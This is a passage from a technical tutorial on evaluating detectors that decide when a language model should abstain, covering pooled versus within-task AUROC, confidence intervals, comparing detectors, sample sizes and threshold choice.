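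More tasks make the problem worse. If *K* equal tasks have scores in separate ranges and every within-task pair is in the right order, pooled AUROC is ½ + 1/(2*K*), or 0.625 for four tasks. This is because only 1/*K* of the pairs are within-task, and half of the cross-task pairs are reversed.

Real scores can show smaller offsets of this kind. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on criminal justice data to give higher scores to people who would not reoffend. Its AUROC was similar for Black and white defendants, at 0.737 and 0.701. However, Black defendants who did not reoffend outscored white defendants who committed a violent offence only 60.4% of the time, while white defendants who did not reoffend outscored Black defendants who committed one 81.3% of the time.

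### Winning in every task is not enough

A detector that beats another in every task won't necessarily beat it in pooled AUROC, as Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* They assume that both detectors use the same labels and that only the task shares change, so each task keeps the same prevalence and score distributions.

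Call the detectors X and Y, and let *d*ᵢⱼ be *A*ᵢⱼ for X minus *A*ᵢⱼ for Y. Subtracting one pooled AUROC from the other gives the comparison identity:

X's lead = Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ πᵢ(1 − πⱼ) *d*ᵢⱼ / [π(1 − π)].

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the sum in the numerator determines which detector has the higher pooled AUROC. If X has the higher AUROC in every task, the within-task terms are positive, but the cross-task terms can be negative and large enough to outweigh them.

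For example, let X be the detector from the previous example, with its two score ranges, and let Y be a detector whose scores don't depend on the task, so that it ranks 80% of pairs correctly both within and across tasks. Within each task, X has an AUROC of 1.00 and Y has 0.80. On an even mix of the two tasks, X's pooled AUROC falls to 0.75, below Y's 0.80. If one task supplies 90% of the queries, X's pooled AUROC is 0.91, which is higher than Y's. X scores higher than Y as long as the smaller task supplies less than about 28% of the queries.

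With two tasks, the identity gives a simple test. Define

*b*₁₁ = π₁(1 − π₁)*d*₁₁,

*b*₂₂ = π₂(1 − π₂)*d*₂₂,

*b*₁₂ = ½[π₁(1 − π₂)*d*₁₂ + π₂(1 − π₁)*d*₂₁].

If X wins in both tasks, it is never behind on a mix of them if and only if *b*₁₂ is at least −√(*b*₁₁*b*₂₂). In the example, *b*₁₁ and *b*₂₂ are both 0.05, so *b*₁₂ would have to be at least −0.05. It is −0.075, so X is behind on some mixes.

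Testing the tasks two at a time isn't always enough either. For example, a third task could have scores in a still higher range, and Y's AUROC could be 17/24, or 0.71. X's pooled AUROC is at least 0.75 on any mix of two tasks, so X beats Y on all of those mixes. But on an even mix of all three tasks, X's AUROC is 0.67, and X loses. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct similar cases for any number of tasks. They also prove that checking every possible mix is coNP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently when there are many tasks.

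The evaluator can instead check a grid of mixes and allow for the gaps between grid points. Suppose the task shares move in steps of 1/*m*, X's smallest lead on the grid is γ, and its largest lead within any one task is *b*. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that X's lead on every mix is at least (*m*γ − *b*)/(*m* − 1). With steps of 1/40, a smallest lead of 0.02 and a largest within-task lead of 0.10, this lower bound is about 0.018. For four tasks, the grid has 12,341 points, which a computer can check quickly.

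### The audit of 35 uncertainty methods

Movahhedrad and colleagues checked whether such reversals occur with real scores by reanalysing 11,019 published answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B. The answers came from four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and CoQA (conversational questions about a story). Each answer had scores from 35 uncertainty methods, which makes 595 pairs of methods. Wrong answers were the positive class, so the labels were model-relative.

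They split the answers into two halves, keeping questions about the same CoQA story together. They used the first half, with equal shares of each task, to pick the expected winner in each pair of methods. On the held-out half, which method won depended on the task mix in 422 of the 595 pairs. The expected winner won on each of the four tasks in 239 pairs, but in 66 of these it lost on some mix of the tasks.

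One of the clearest cases compares the probability of the whole answer with a measure of how much sampled answers contradict each other. On the held-out half, answer probability had the higher AUROC in every task, and it was 0.080 higher when the tasks were pooled in equal shares. On an even mix of GSM8K and TriviaQA, it was 0.079 lower. Starting from equal shares, moving about 17% of the queries to other tasks was enough to make it 0.01 lower.

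For the count of 66, the researchers searched for losing mixes in the same half of the data on which they counted the losses. They also ran a stricter test, choosing mixes on the first half and checking them on the held-out half. In 62 pairs, the expected winner won every task on the first half but lost on some mix. On the held-out half, it lost again on the same mix in 55 of those pairs, and in 40 of the 55 it still won all four tasks. Chance therefore doesn't explain most of the reversals.

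Label errors may explain many of these reversals. The published CoQA labels required an exact match with a reference answer, and a more lenient rule changed 676 of the 2,000 labels. Only 13 of the 62 reversals persisted on the held-out half under the original labels and two alternative sets. The loss of answer probability described above was one of those 13. The largest reversal that the researchers highlight, a deficit of 0.123, became a lead of more than 0.20 under either alternative.

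All the reversals in the audit occurred on mixes of only two tasks, so the three-task case remains theoretical. Movahhedrad and colleagues don't claim that reversals are common in deployment or that every mix they tested is realistic. In a second study, they compared confidence scores for an image classifier on four families of corrupted images. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one score was better in every family, and that score was never worse on any mix.

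### Aligning the scores across tasks

Differences in score range caused the 66 reversals. To remove these differences, Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its approximate percentile among the first-half scores from the same task. This needs no labels and keeps the order of queries within each task. After the change, none of the 239 winners lost on any mix.

The rank formula for AUROC explains why this works. If a detector has the same overall score distribution in every task, a query's percentile in the pooled set is the same as its percentile in its own task. The comparison identity then reduces to

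X's lead = Σᵢ *q*ᵢπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)*d*ᵢᵢ / [π(1 − π)].

Only differences within tasks remain, so a detector that beats another in every task also beats it on every mix of tasks. Which detector ranked higher still depended on the mix in 347 of the 595 pairs, because many detectors win in some tasks and lose in others.

Alignment raises pooled AUROC from 0.75 to 1 in the example with two score ranges, but it can also remove useful information. Suppose two tasks of equal size are 90% and 10% unanswerable, and a detector scores every unanswerable query above every answerable one across both tasks, with no ties. Its pooled AUROC is 1. After alignment, the first task's unanswerable queries occupy percentiles 10 to 100, while the second task's answerable queries occupy percentiles 0 to 90. Many answerable queries now rank above unanswerable ones, and pooled AUROC drops to 0.68.

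Alignment also has to work on new queries. In a smaller test with Qwen3 1.7B, four methods won in every task on the first half, but one of them lost by 0.037 on the held-out half at a mix chosen in advance. After alignment it still lost by 0.026, although the uncertainty interval included zero. Imperfect alignment is a possible cause, because the researchers had only 100 questions from each of the two tasks in that mix to estimate the percentiles.

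### Ranking across outputs and within one output

The same decomposition applies when each group is a single question or output. In their SALT benchmark, Amit and colleagues divide long answers into small units, such as the entries of a matrix, and test whether a model's confidence separates correct units from wrong ones. Their macro-AUROC compares units from all outputs, while micro-AUROC compares only units from the same output.

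A model that is confident on easy problems and unsure on hard ones can have a high macro-AUROC even if it can't locate the wrong entry in any one matrix. For many models, micro-AUROC on the smallest units was between 0.45 and 0.70. A system that decides whether to show a whole answer can still use confidence scores like these, but one that marks doubtful entries within an answer needs a high micro-AUROC.

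The terms are easy to confuse because Movahhedrad and colleagues use "macro-average" for the average of within-task AUROCs, which is nearly the opposite of what Amit and colleagues call macro-AUROC.

When a test set includes several answers to each question, pairs of answers to different questions can largely determine the pooled AUROC. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested a confidence score based on token probabilities with five models on maths and science questions. Averaged over models and datasets, the score ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly when the two answers were to different questions, but only 58.3% when they were to the same question. Pooled AUROC was 0.799 because about 99% of the pairs were answers to different questions.

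Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found an even larger gap for a probe that reads a model's activations after four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC for predicting success was 0.849 when problems were pooled, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Bulut points out that if a test set has only one attempt per problem, every pair compares attempts at different problems, so a high AUROC can't show that the probe has learned anything about the attempt itself.

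*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) notes that methods that give each question a single score always have a within-question AUROC of 50%. This isn't a flaw in a detector that reads only the query, because such a detector is used to decide which questions to answer, and only pairs drawn from different questions test that.

### Which AUROC to report

If each task has its own threshold, the evaluator should report within-task AUROCs, because the system never has to compare scores from different tasks. Separate thresholds require the system to know which task each query belongs to. A table of AUROCs for each task is better than an average alone, since an average can hide a task on which the detector fails.

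An average also depends on its weights. Zhou and colleagues' same-question figure was 58.3% with all pairs weighted equally and 61.5% with all questions weighted equally. Weighting pairs equally gives more influence to questions with many answers of both kinds.

If one threshold serves all tasks, pooled AUROC is the relevant measure, but the test set should have the task shares and prevalences expected in deployment. If it doesn't, the evaluator can calculate each *A*ᵢⱼ from the existing scores and put the expected shares and prevalences into the decomposition. This assumes that the score distributions within each task and class stay the same.

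If the mix of tasks may change, the evaluator should report both measures and recalculate pooled AUROC for a range of plausible mixes. It's best to choose that range before seeing the results, because a wide enough range could make many comparisons look unstable and a narrow one could hide a reversal.

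## Sampling error when one class is small

A test set is a sample of the queries a system might get, so the AUROC measured on it differs by chance from the value that an unlimited supply of such queries would give. Class imbalance doesn't bias AUROC, but it affects how far a single result is likely to be from that value, which depends mostly on the size of the smaller class.

With 20 unanswerable queries, each one has a weight of 1/20 in the AUROC. Moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower AUROC by 0.05, regardless of the number of answerable queries. With 500 unanswerable queries, the same move would lower it by 0.002.

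### The Hanley–McNeil standard error

The standard error (SE) is the standard deviation that AUROC would have over many test sets of the same size. Hanley and McNeil give this formula:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*).

Here *A* is the AUROC, *m* the number of unanswerable queries and *n* the number of answerable ones. *Q*₁ is the chance that two random unanswerable queries both outscore one random answerable query. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random unanswerable query outscores two random answerable ones. An evaluator who already has the scores can estimate both by counting. For use before the test, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), which are exact if the scores in each class follow exponential distributions.

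For an AUROC of 0.80, *Q*₁ is 0.667, *Q*₂ is 0.711 and *A*² is 0.64. With 20 unanswerable and 980 answerable queries,

SE² = (0.16 + 19 × 0.0267 + 979 × 0.0711) / 19,600 = 0.0036,

so the standard error is 0.060. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side.

| Unanswerable | Answerable | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.038 | 0.80 ± 0.07 |
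| 20 | 980 | 0.060 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |

All three test sets have 1,000 queries, but the last one can't distinguish a mediocre detector from a very good one.

Adding answerable queries soon makes little difference to the standard error. For 20 unanswerable queries, it is 0.071 with 20 answerable ones, 0.062 with 100 and 0.060 with 980. It would still be 0.060 with 9,800, because SE² can't fall below (*Q*₂ − *A*²)/*m*. A set of only 80 queries, 40 from each class, would have a standard error of 0.050.

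Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error hardly depends on the shape of the score distributions, but this holds better for balanced classes than for unbalanced ones. If the scores in both classes followed normal distributions with equal spread, the standard error would still be 0.014 with 500 queries of each class, but it would be 0.049 instead of 0.060 with 20 unanswerable and 980 answerable queries. With the same 20 and 980, it would be 0.089 if 80% of the unanswerable queries outscored every answerable one and the other 20% scored below them all. A test set that mixes an easy kind of unanswerable query with a kind the detector always misses comes close to this case. The approximations are therefore best used for planning, and the final interval should be calculated from the scores themselves.

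Wide confidence intervals for AUROC are common in practice. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated test sets from the outputs of 19 classifiers on 12 imaging tasks. The typical 95% interval for class-averaged AUROC was still more than 0.05 wide with 1,000 cases. On very small sets, the ranking of classifiers can even depend on how results from cross-validation folds are combined. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tests hallucination detectors on 30 queries. Averaging AUROC over the folds put one detector first with 0.731, but pooling the folds gave it 0.688, behind another detector with 0.728.

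### Resampling within each class

The bootstrap estimates sampling error without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. The evaluator draws *m* unanswerable queries and *n* answerable ones with replacement, so some queries appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then computes AUROC on this resample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting AUROC values form the 95% confidence interval.

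Resampling within each class keeps the class counts fixed. If the evaluator drew from all the queries together, a test set with 20 unanswerable queries would produce some resamples with 12 and others with 28. In the ten-query example, about 3% of resamples would contain no unanswerable queries and would have no AUROC. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards resamples with only one class. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe *pROC*, a widely used R package that avoids the problem by resampling within each class by default. They recommend 10,000 resamples for a fair estimate of the second significant digit.

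*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, computes its bootstrap intervals by resampling within each class. Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.743 on TriviaQA (interval 0.723 to 0.763) and 0.595 on the smaller TruthfulQA (interval 0.512 to 0.669). These intervals cover only the choice of test queries, since the researchers didn't regenerate or relabel the answers, or refit the detectors. A bootstrap interval also can't show bias from wrong labels, because resampling reuses the same labels.

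### Queries that come in groups

The ordinary bootstrap treats every query as independent. But ten questions about one passage, or ten generated from one template, tend to get similar scores, so they contain less information than ten unrelated questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's average score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

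The remedy is to resample whole groups, drawing passages or templates with replacement and keeping all the queries that belong to each one. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested this for AUROC by simulating 100 animals with six blood tests each. When results from the same animal were substantially correlated, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true AUROC 55% to 82% of the time. Resampling whole animals raised this to about 94%.

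If each group contains queries of only one class, the evaluator can resample groups separately within each class. If a group contains an answerable and an unanswerable version of the same question, the evaluator must draw both together. Several sampled answers to one question also form a group. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, provides group resampling for this case.

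Some researchers also resample the queries inside each chosen group. In Pang and colleagues' simulations, this widened the intervals and made them too wide when the grouping hardly mattered. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that, for precision and recall, the extra step helped when each person contributed a moderate number of texts but made the intervals too wide when each contributed only a few.

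No resampling method can make up for having very few groups. If 100 unanswerable queries come from five templates, the test set contains only five kinds of unanswerable query.

### Intervals near 1

The usual interval, AUROC ± 1.96 standard errors, assumes that chance errors are equally likely in both directions. This assumption fails when the true AUROC is near 1, because the estimate can be only slightly too high but much too low. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) simulated test sets with 20 cases in each class and a true AUROC of about 0.9. Two standard versions of the symmetric interval contained the true value only 88% and 89% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

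An interval on the logit scale did much better. The logit of *A* is ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)), and its standard error is roughly SE/(*A*(1 − *A*)). The evaluator computes the interval for the logit and converts both ends back to AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.97 with 20 unanswerable and 980 answerable queries, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is 0.027. The symmetric interval then runs from 0.92 to 1.02, although AUROC cannot exceed 1, while the logit interval runs from 0.84 to 0.99. Cutting the symmetric interval off at 1 would fix the upper end but leave the lower end too high.

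Kottas and colleagues also propose a simple interval formula that needs only the AUROC and the total number of cases. For a given AUROC and total, it gives the same interval whether 20 or 500 of the queries are unanswerable. The formula worked reasonably well for balanced classes, but when one class was nine times the size of the other, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only 76% of the time. The logit interval's coverage fell only slightly below 95%.

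If the observed AUROC is exactly 1, the logit interval is undefined, and every bootstrap resample also gives 1, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The true AUROC could still be well below 1. For example, if 14% of unanswerable queries scored below every answerable one and the rest scored above, the true AUROC would be 0.86. But about 5% of random samples of 20 unanswerable queries would include none of the low-scoring ones, and would therefore give an observed AUROC of 1.

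### Comparing two detectors

Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85 on the same 50 unanswerable and 950 answerable queries. Their separate 95% intervals are 0.73 to 0.87 and 0.78 to 0.92. The large overlap between these intervals doesn't settle which detector is better.

One reason is arithmetic. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but for independent estimates a gap of 2.77 is already significant at the 5% level. The other reason is that the detectors share their queries. An unusually hard sample lowers both AUROCs, so part of the chance error cancels in the difference:

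SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* SE₁ SE₂),

where *r* is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated test sets.

| Correlation *r* | SE of the difference | 95% interval for the difference of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | −0.051 to 0.151 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | −0.021 to 0.121 |
| 0.8 | 0.023 | 0.005 to 0.095 |

The separate intervals are the same in every row, but only the last row provides good evidence that the second detector is better.

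The paired bootstrap accounts for the correlation between the two detectors' AUROCs. The evaluator draws a resample of the queries, computes both AUROCs on it, records the difference, and repeats this many times. If the middle 95% of the recorded differences excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced a test that needs no resampling. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates* explains that it can be calculated from "placements". An unanswerable query's placement is the share of answerable queries that score lower, and an answerable query's placement is the share of unanswerable queries that score higher. In the ten-query example, the unanswerable placements are 1, 6/7 and 4/7, and the answerable ones are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3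 and four 1s. Both lists average 17/21, the AUROC. Dividing the variance of each list by its length and adding the results gives the squared standard error, so the standard error is 0.16.

To compare two detectors, the evaluator subtracts one detector's placement from the other's for each query and applies the same calculation to the differences. The evaluator then divides the difference in AUROC by its standard error and compares the result with 1.96. Robin and colleagues found that DeLong's test and the bootstrap agree closely. DeLong's test is faster, but its standard version assumes independent queries, so grouped queries need a paired bootstrap over groups.

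Both methods require the same queries and labels for both detectors. *Pinocchio* (2026), which tests uncertainty scores for language models, applies DeLong's test to methods evaluated on the same 1,953 examples and leaves out two methods run on only 1,376. Its own score had an interval from 0.847 to 0.879, while the best remaining baseline had one from 0.624 to 0.673. These intervals are far enough apart to show the difference without DeLong's test.

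Kim and colleagues' October 2026 study of visual answerability is a closer contest. Their test set had 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable pairs of an image and a question. The baseline was the InstructBLIP model's confidence in its answer, with an AUROC of 0.539. They used a paired bootstrap to compare other scores with it:

| Score | AUROC | Difference from confidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
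| Match between image and question | 0.543 | +0.004 | −0.030 to 0.038 |
| Drop in confidence after hiding the relevant part of the image | 0.500 | −0.038 | −0.070 to −0.006 |

The first score had the highest AUROC in the study, but its lead over confidence could easily be chance. The interval for the difference doesn't show that the two are equally good either, since it includes differences of about 0.03 in either direction. The second score was worse than confidence, but an evaluator who only checked whether their separate intervals overlapped would have missed this. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, those intervals would be 0.475 to 0.526 for the second score and 0.514 to 0.564 for confidence.

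Pairing narrowed the intervals only slightly. The study's intervals for the two differences were ±0.034 and ±0.032, and treating the samples as independent would have made each about ±0.036. The scores probably rank the queries too differently for much of the error to cancel. Balancing the classes narrowed the intervals far more. If only 40 of the 2,000 pairs had been unanswerable, the interval for a single AUROC of 0.54 would have been ±0.09 instead of ±0.025.

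Kim and colleagues inspected the test set while developing their analysis, and a bootstrap can't correct for that. As a check, they held their methods fixed and ran cross-validation on the training data, where average AUROCs were also low, from 0.514 to 0.529.

### How many unanswerable queries to collect

The same formula can be used to plan a test. For an interval of ±*h*, the standard error must be *h*/1.96. If answerable queries are plentiful, the number of unanswerable queries needed is about

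*m* = (*Q*₂ − *A*²) × (1.96/*h*)².

For an expected AUROC of 0.80 and an interval of ±0.05, the number of unanswerable queries needed when answerable queries are plentiful is 0.0711 × 1,537, which rounds up to 110. When there are fewer answerable queries, the full formula gives the number needed.

| 95% interval | Equal number of answerable queries | Ten times as many | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
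| ±0.10 | 39 | 29 | 28 |
| ±0.05 | 151 | 114 | 110 |
| ±0.02 | 940 | 709 | 683 |

Each entry is a number of unanswerable queries. If the queries come in groups with similar scores, the number of groups should be close to the entry.

The number of unanswerable queries needed depends on how their scores are spread. In the extreme case where each one scores either above or below all the answerable queries, an interval of ±0.05 requires 246 unanswerable queries instead of 110. With a small pilot, one can estimate the variance of the unanswerable placements and use it in place of *Q*₂ − *A*² in the formula.

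If 2% of users' queries are unanswerable, finding about 110 of them requires labelling about 5,500 randomly sampled queries. Writing extra unanswerable queries takes less work, but the AUROC then measures performance on the written queries, which may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

Comparing two detectors often takes more data than evaluating one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that 176 cases of each class per detector are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. That figure assumes separate test sets. If both detectors run on the same queries and their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, about 88 cases of each class would be enough.

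## Turning scores into an abstention rule

A deployed system uses one threshold, so it operates at a single point on the ROC curve. AUROC averages TPR over every FPR from 0 to 1, including many that no user would accept.

### Precision when unanswerable queries are rare

Suppose an evaluator picks a threshold with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the detector's AUROC would be 0.965. The table shows the detector's results at this threshold for 10,000 queries.

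| Prevalence | Unanswerable queries caught | Needless abstentions | Precision | Share of answered queries that are unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 0.08 | 0.1% |

At 1% prevalence, eleven of every twelve abstentions are needless, even though the detector and its threshold are the same as in the first row. The detector cuts the share of answers that go to unanswerable queries from 1% to 0.1%, so it may still be worth using, depending on how much harm the 990 needless abstentions do.

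To keep both TPR and precision at 0.90, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.5% at 5% prevalence and 0.1% at 1% prevalence. When unanswerable queries are rare, the useful part of the ROC curve is often a thin strip at its left edge, which contributes very little to AUROC.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and perform very differently in that strip. Detector A's ROC curve goes straight up from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6), then in a straight line to (1, 1). Detector B's goes in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1), then across to (1, 1). Both have an AUROC of 0.80.

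Classifier A scores 60% of the unanswerable queries above every answerable one but can't distinguish the other 40% from answerable queries. Classifier B scores 60% of the answerable queries below every unanswerable one but can't distinguish the rest from unanswerable queries. So A is good at finding queries that are certainly unanswerable, and B is good at finding queries that are certainly safe to answer.

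| FPR | A's TPR | B's TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A system that can tolerate needless abstentions on only 5% of answerable queries would catch about five times as many unanswerable ones with A as with B. If missing an unanswerable query is unacceptable, B is far better, because A catches them all only by abstaining on every query.

### Weighing the two mistakes

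Choosing between these detectors, or between two thresholds, requires a view on how bad each mistake is. Let *c*ₙ be the cost of a needless abstention and *c*ₘ the cost of a missed one, meaning an answer to an unanswerable query. The average cost per query is

(1 − π) × FPR × *c*ₙ + π × (1 − TPR) × *c*ₘ.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both rates. The rise in FPR adds (1 − π)*c*ₙ times that rise to the cost, and the rise in TPR saves π*c*ₘ times that rise. Lowering the threshold therefore pays as long as the rise in TPR divided by the rise in FPR, which is the slope of the ROC curve, is greater than

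(1 − π)/π × *c*ₙ/*c*ₘ.

If the ROC curve is smooth and flattens from left to right, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is at the point where the slope equals this value. If the curve has corners, that threshold is at the corner where the slope drops below this value.

If 5% of queries are unanswerable and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the critical slope is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A's curve is vertical up to its corner and then has a slope of 0.4, so the best rule for A is to stop at the corner, which catches 60% of unanswerable queries with no needless abstentions. B's curve is never steeper than 2.5, so a system with B should never abstain. Out of 1,000 queries, it would answer all 50 unanswerable ones, while a system with A would answer 20.

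The comparison changes when a missed abstention carries a larger penalty than a needless one. The next table gives each detector's lowest possible total penalty per 1,000 queries at 5% prevalence, with a penalty of 1 for each needless abstention.

| Cost of a missed abstention | Best rule with A | Cost with A | Best rule with B | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catch 60%, none needless | 20 | Never abstain | 50 |
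| 10 | Catch 60%, none needless | 200 | Catch all, FPR 0.4 | 380 |
| 30 | Catch 60%, none needless | 600 | Catch all, FPR 0.4 | 380 |

Detector B is the better choice when a missed abstention is more than 19 times as harmful as a needless one. Few evaluators could state this ratio precisely, but many could say whether it is closer to 2 or 100, which is enough to choose a detector here. If the plausible range includes 19, the evaluator can at least report that the choice depends on the ratio.

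Some thresholds are never the best choice, however we weight missed and needless abstentions. In the ten-query example, a threshold of 0.8 catches the same unanswerable query as a threshold of 0.9 but adds a needless abstention. If both kinds of mistake count equally, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7 tie at two mistakes each. If a missed abstention counts three times as much as a needless one, the best threshold is 0.4, which catches all three unanswerable queries but adds three needless abstentions.

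If the scores are calibrated probabilities that a query is unanswerable, the evaluator can set the abstention threshold without the ROC curve. Abstaining has the lower expected loss whenever the score is above *c*ₙ/(*c*ₙ + *c*ₘ), where *c*ₙ is the loss from a needless abstention and *c*ₘ is the loss from a missed one. If a missed abstention is nine times as bad as a needless one, the system should abstain when the score is above 10%. A high AUROC doesn't show that the scores are calibrated.

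The consequences of abstaining also depend on what the system does instead of answering. Chen and colleagues used their score to decide when a small model should look up documents or pass the question to a larger model, instead of answering from memory. A needless abstention then uses some computing time but doesn't leave the user without an answer, so the best threshold is lower. On trivia questions, they found thresholds that avoided some lookups without reducing accuracy.

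### Measuring only part of the curve

An evaluator who knows roughly which FPRs are acceptable can ignore the rest of the curve. The simplest measure is TPR at a fixed FPR. At an FPR of 0.05, for example, the TPR is 0.62 for A and 0.125 for B. Researchers who study privacy attacks on machine learning models sometimes report TPR at an FPR of 0.001%, because an attack that exposes a few people with near certainty is more serious than one that does slightly better than chance on everyone.

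Partial AUROC is the area under a chosen section of the curve. For FPRs from 0 to 0.05, it is 0.0305 for A and 0.0031 for B. Dividing by the width of the section gives the average TPR within it, 0.61 for A and 0.06 for B. Some software, including scikit-learn, rescales the area so that random scores get 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On that scale A gets 0.80 and B gets 0.52, so a paper that reports partial AUROC needs to state the scale as well as the range. An evaluator who is mainly worried about missed abstentions can instead measure only the part of the curve above a chosen TPR, such as 0.9.

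The choice of FPR range can decide which classifier scores higher. Between FPRs of 0.1 and 0.3, A has an average TPR of 0.68 and B has 0.50. Between 0.2 and 0.4, A has 0.72 and B has 0.75. The evaluator should therefore fix the range before seeing any results, preferably based on what users will tolerate.

These measures are also noisier than AUROC. With 50 unanswerable and 950 answerable queries, the 95% interval for A's AUROC would be about ±0.09, while the interval for its TPR at an FPR of 0.05 would be about ±0.13. Setting a threshold for a very low FPR also requires many answerable queries. With 950, an FPR of 0.1% allows less than one needless abstention, so the evaluator can't locate the threshold. Extra answerable queries help here, even though they soon stop making AUROC more precise.

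### Setting the threshold on separate data

The threshold with the highest accuracy on a test set is partly fitted to chance variation in that set. Suppose a detector's scores are random and the test set has 20 queries of each class. If the evaluator picks the threshold with the highest accuracy on those 40 queries, that accuracy will average about 59%, but it will be 50% on new queries.

Setting an abstention threshold requires one set of labelled queries for choosing it and another for measuring the results, plus a third if the detector needs training. The usual procedure, described in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), is to pick a measure and a target value, find a threshold that reaches the target on calibration data, and check whether it still does on test data. If it doesn't, according to the paper, the test data may differ from the calibration data,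 or the uncertainty method may be sensitive to the choice of threshold.

A threshold set on a small calibration set can miss its target FPR even when the data has not changed between calibration and test. If an evaluator uses 100 answerable queries to set a threshold for an FPR of 5%, the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Reporting the TPR and FPR measured on the test set, rather than the target FPR, will reveal the error.

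A change in prevalence is a reason to reset the threshold. For the detector in the first table, with normally distributed scores and both kinds of mistake weighted equally, the best threshold at 50% prevalence has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. If prevalence falls to 5% and the threshold stays the same, the system makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 queries, 95 of them needless abstentions. It would make only 50 if it never abstained. Raising the threshold until TPR is 0.55 and FPR is 0.8% reduces the total to about 30, so the detector is still useful at 5% prevalence.

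AUROC can't warn the evaluator about this, because it is the same before and after. The abstention rate can. If TPR and FPR haven't changed, then

π = (abstention rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

If a system with the rates above abstains on 14% of its queries, the prevalence of unanswerable queries is (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80, or 5%. This estimate needs no new labels, but it assumes that the score distributions within each class have stayed the same. If users have started asking different kinds of question, the evaluator needs a fresh labelled sample to re-estimate TPR and FPR.

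A threshold set for an FPR of 5% still gives an FPR of 5% when only prevalence changes. Precision depends on prevalence, so a threshold set for a precision of 90% no longer gives 90% after the same change.

### Good rankings with badly placed thresholds

Language models sometimes abstain without any detector, so they have a threshold of their own. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks at the moment just before a model writes its first token. It compares the model's strongest preference for a token that begins an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear", with its strongest preference for any other token. The difference is a score, and zero is the natural threshold. In 97.6% of cases, the side of zero on which the score fell matched whether the model went on to abstain or answer.

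They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The labels were intrinsic, meaning that a question counted as unanswerable if it had no definitive answer or if the passages supplied with it didn't contain one. Across the 30 model-dataset pairs, AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 and averaged 0.811. Yet on average 27% of unanswerable questions scored on the answering side of zero, and their detailed results show that 29% of answerable questions scored on the abstaining side.

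Pairs with nearly the same AUROC made opposite mistakes:

| Model and dataset | AUROC | Unanswerable questions answered | Needless abstentions (FPR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 0.875 | 1.6% | 74.0% | 62% |
| Ministral 3 3B, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.868 | 28.4% | 13.4% | 79% |
| Ministral 3 14B, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.862 | 51.8% | 4.6% | 72% |

The Llama model abstains on three quarters of the questions it should answer, and the larger Ministral model answers half of the questions it should abstain on. Much of this error can be fixed by moving the threshold. If the Llama model's scores were roughly normal with equal spread for answerable and unanswerable questions, moving its threshold would raise accuracy from 62% to about 79%.

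Many decisions can change while AUROC barely changes. In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues switched off the parts of each model that push it towards abstaining. On average, 17.1% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and 7.8% changed the other way. AUROC fell by only 0.03.

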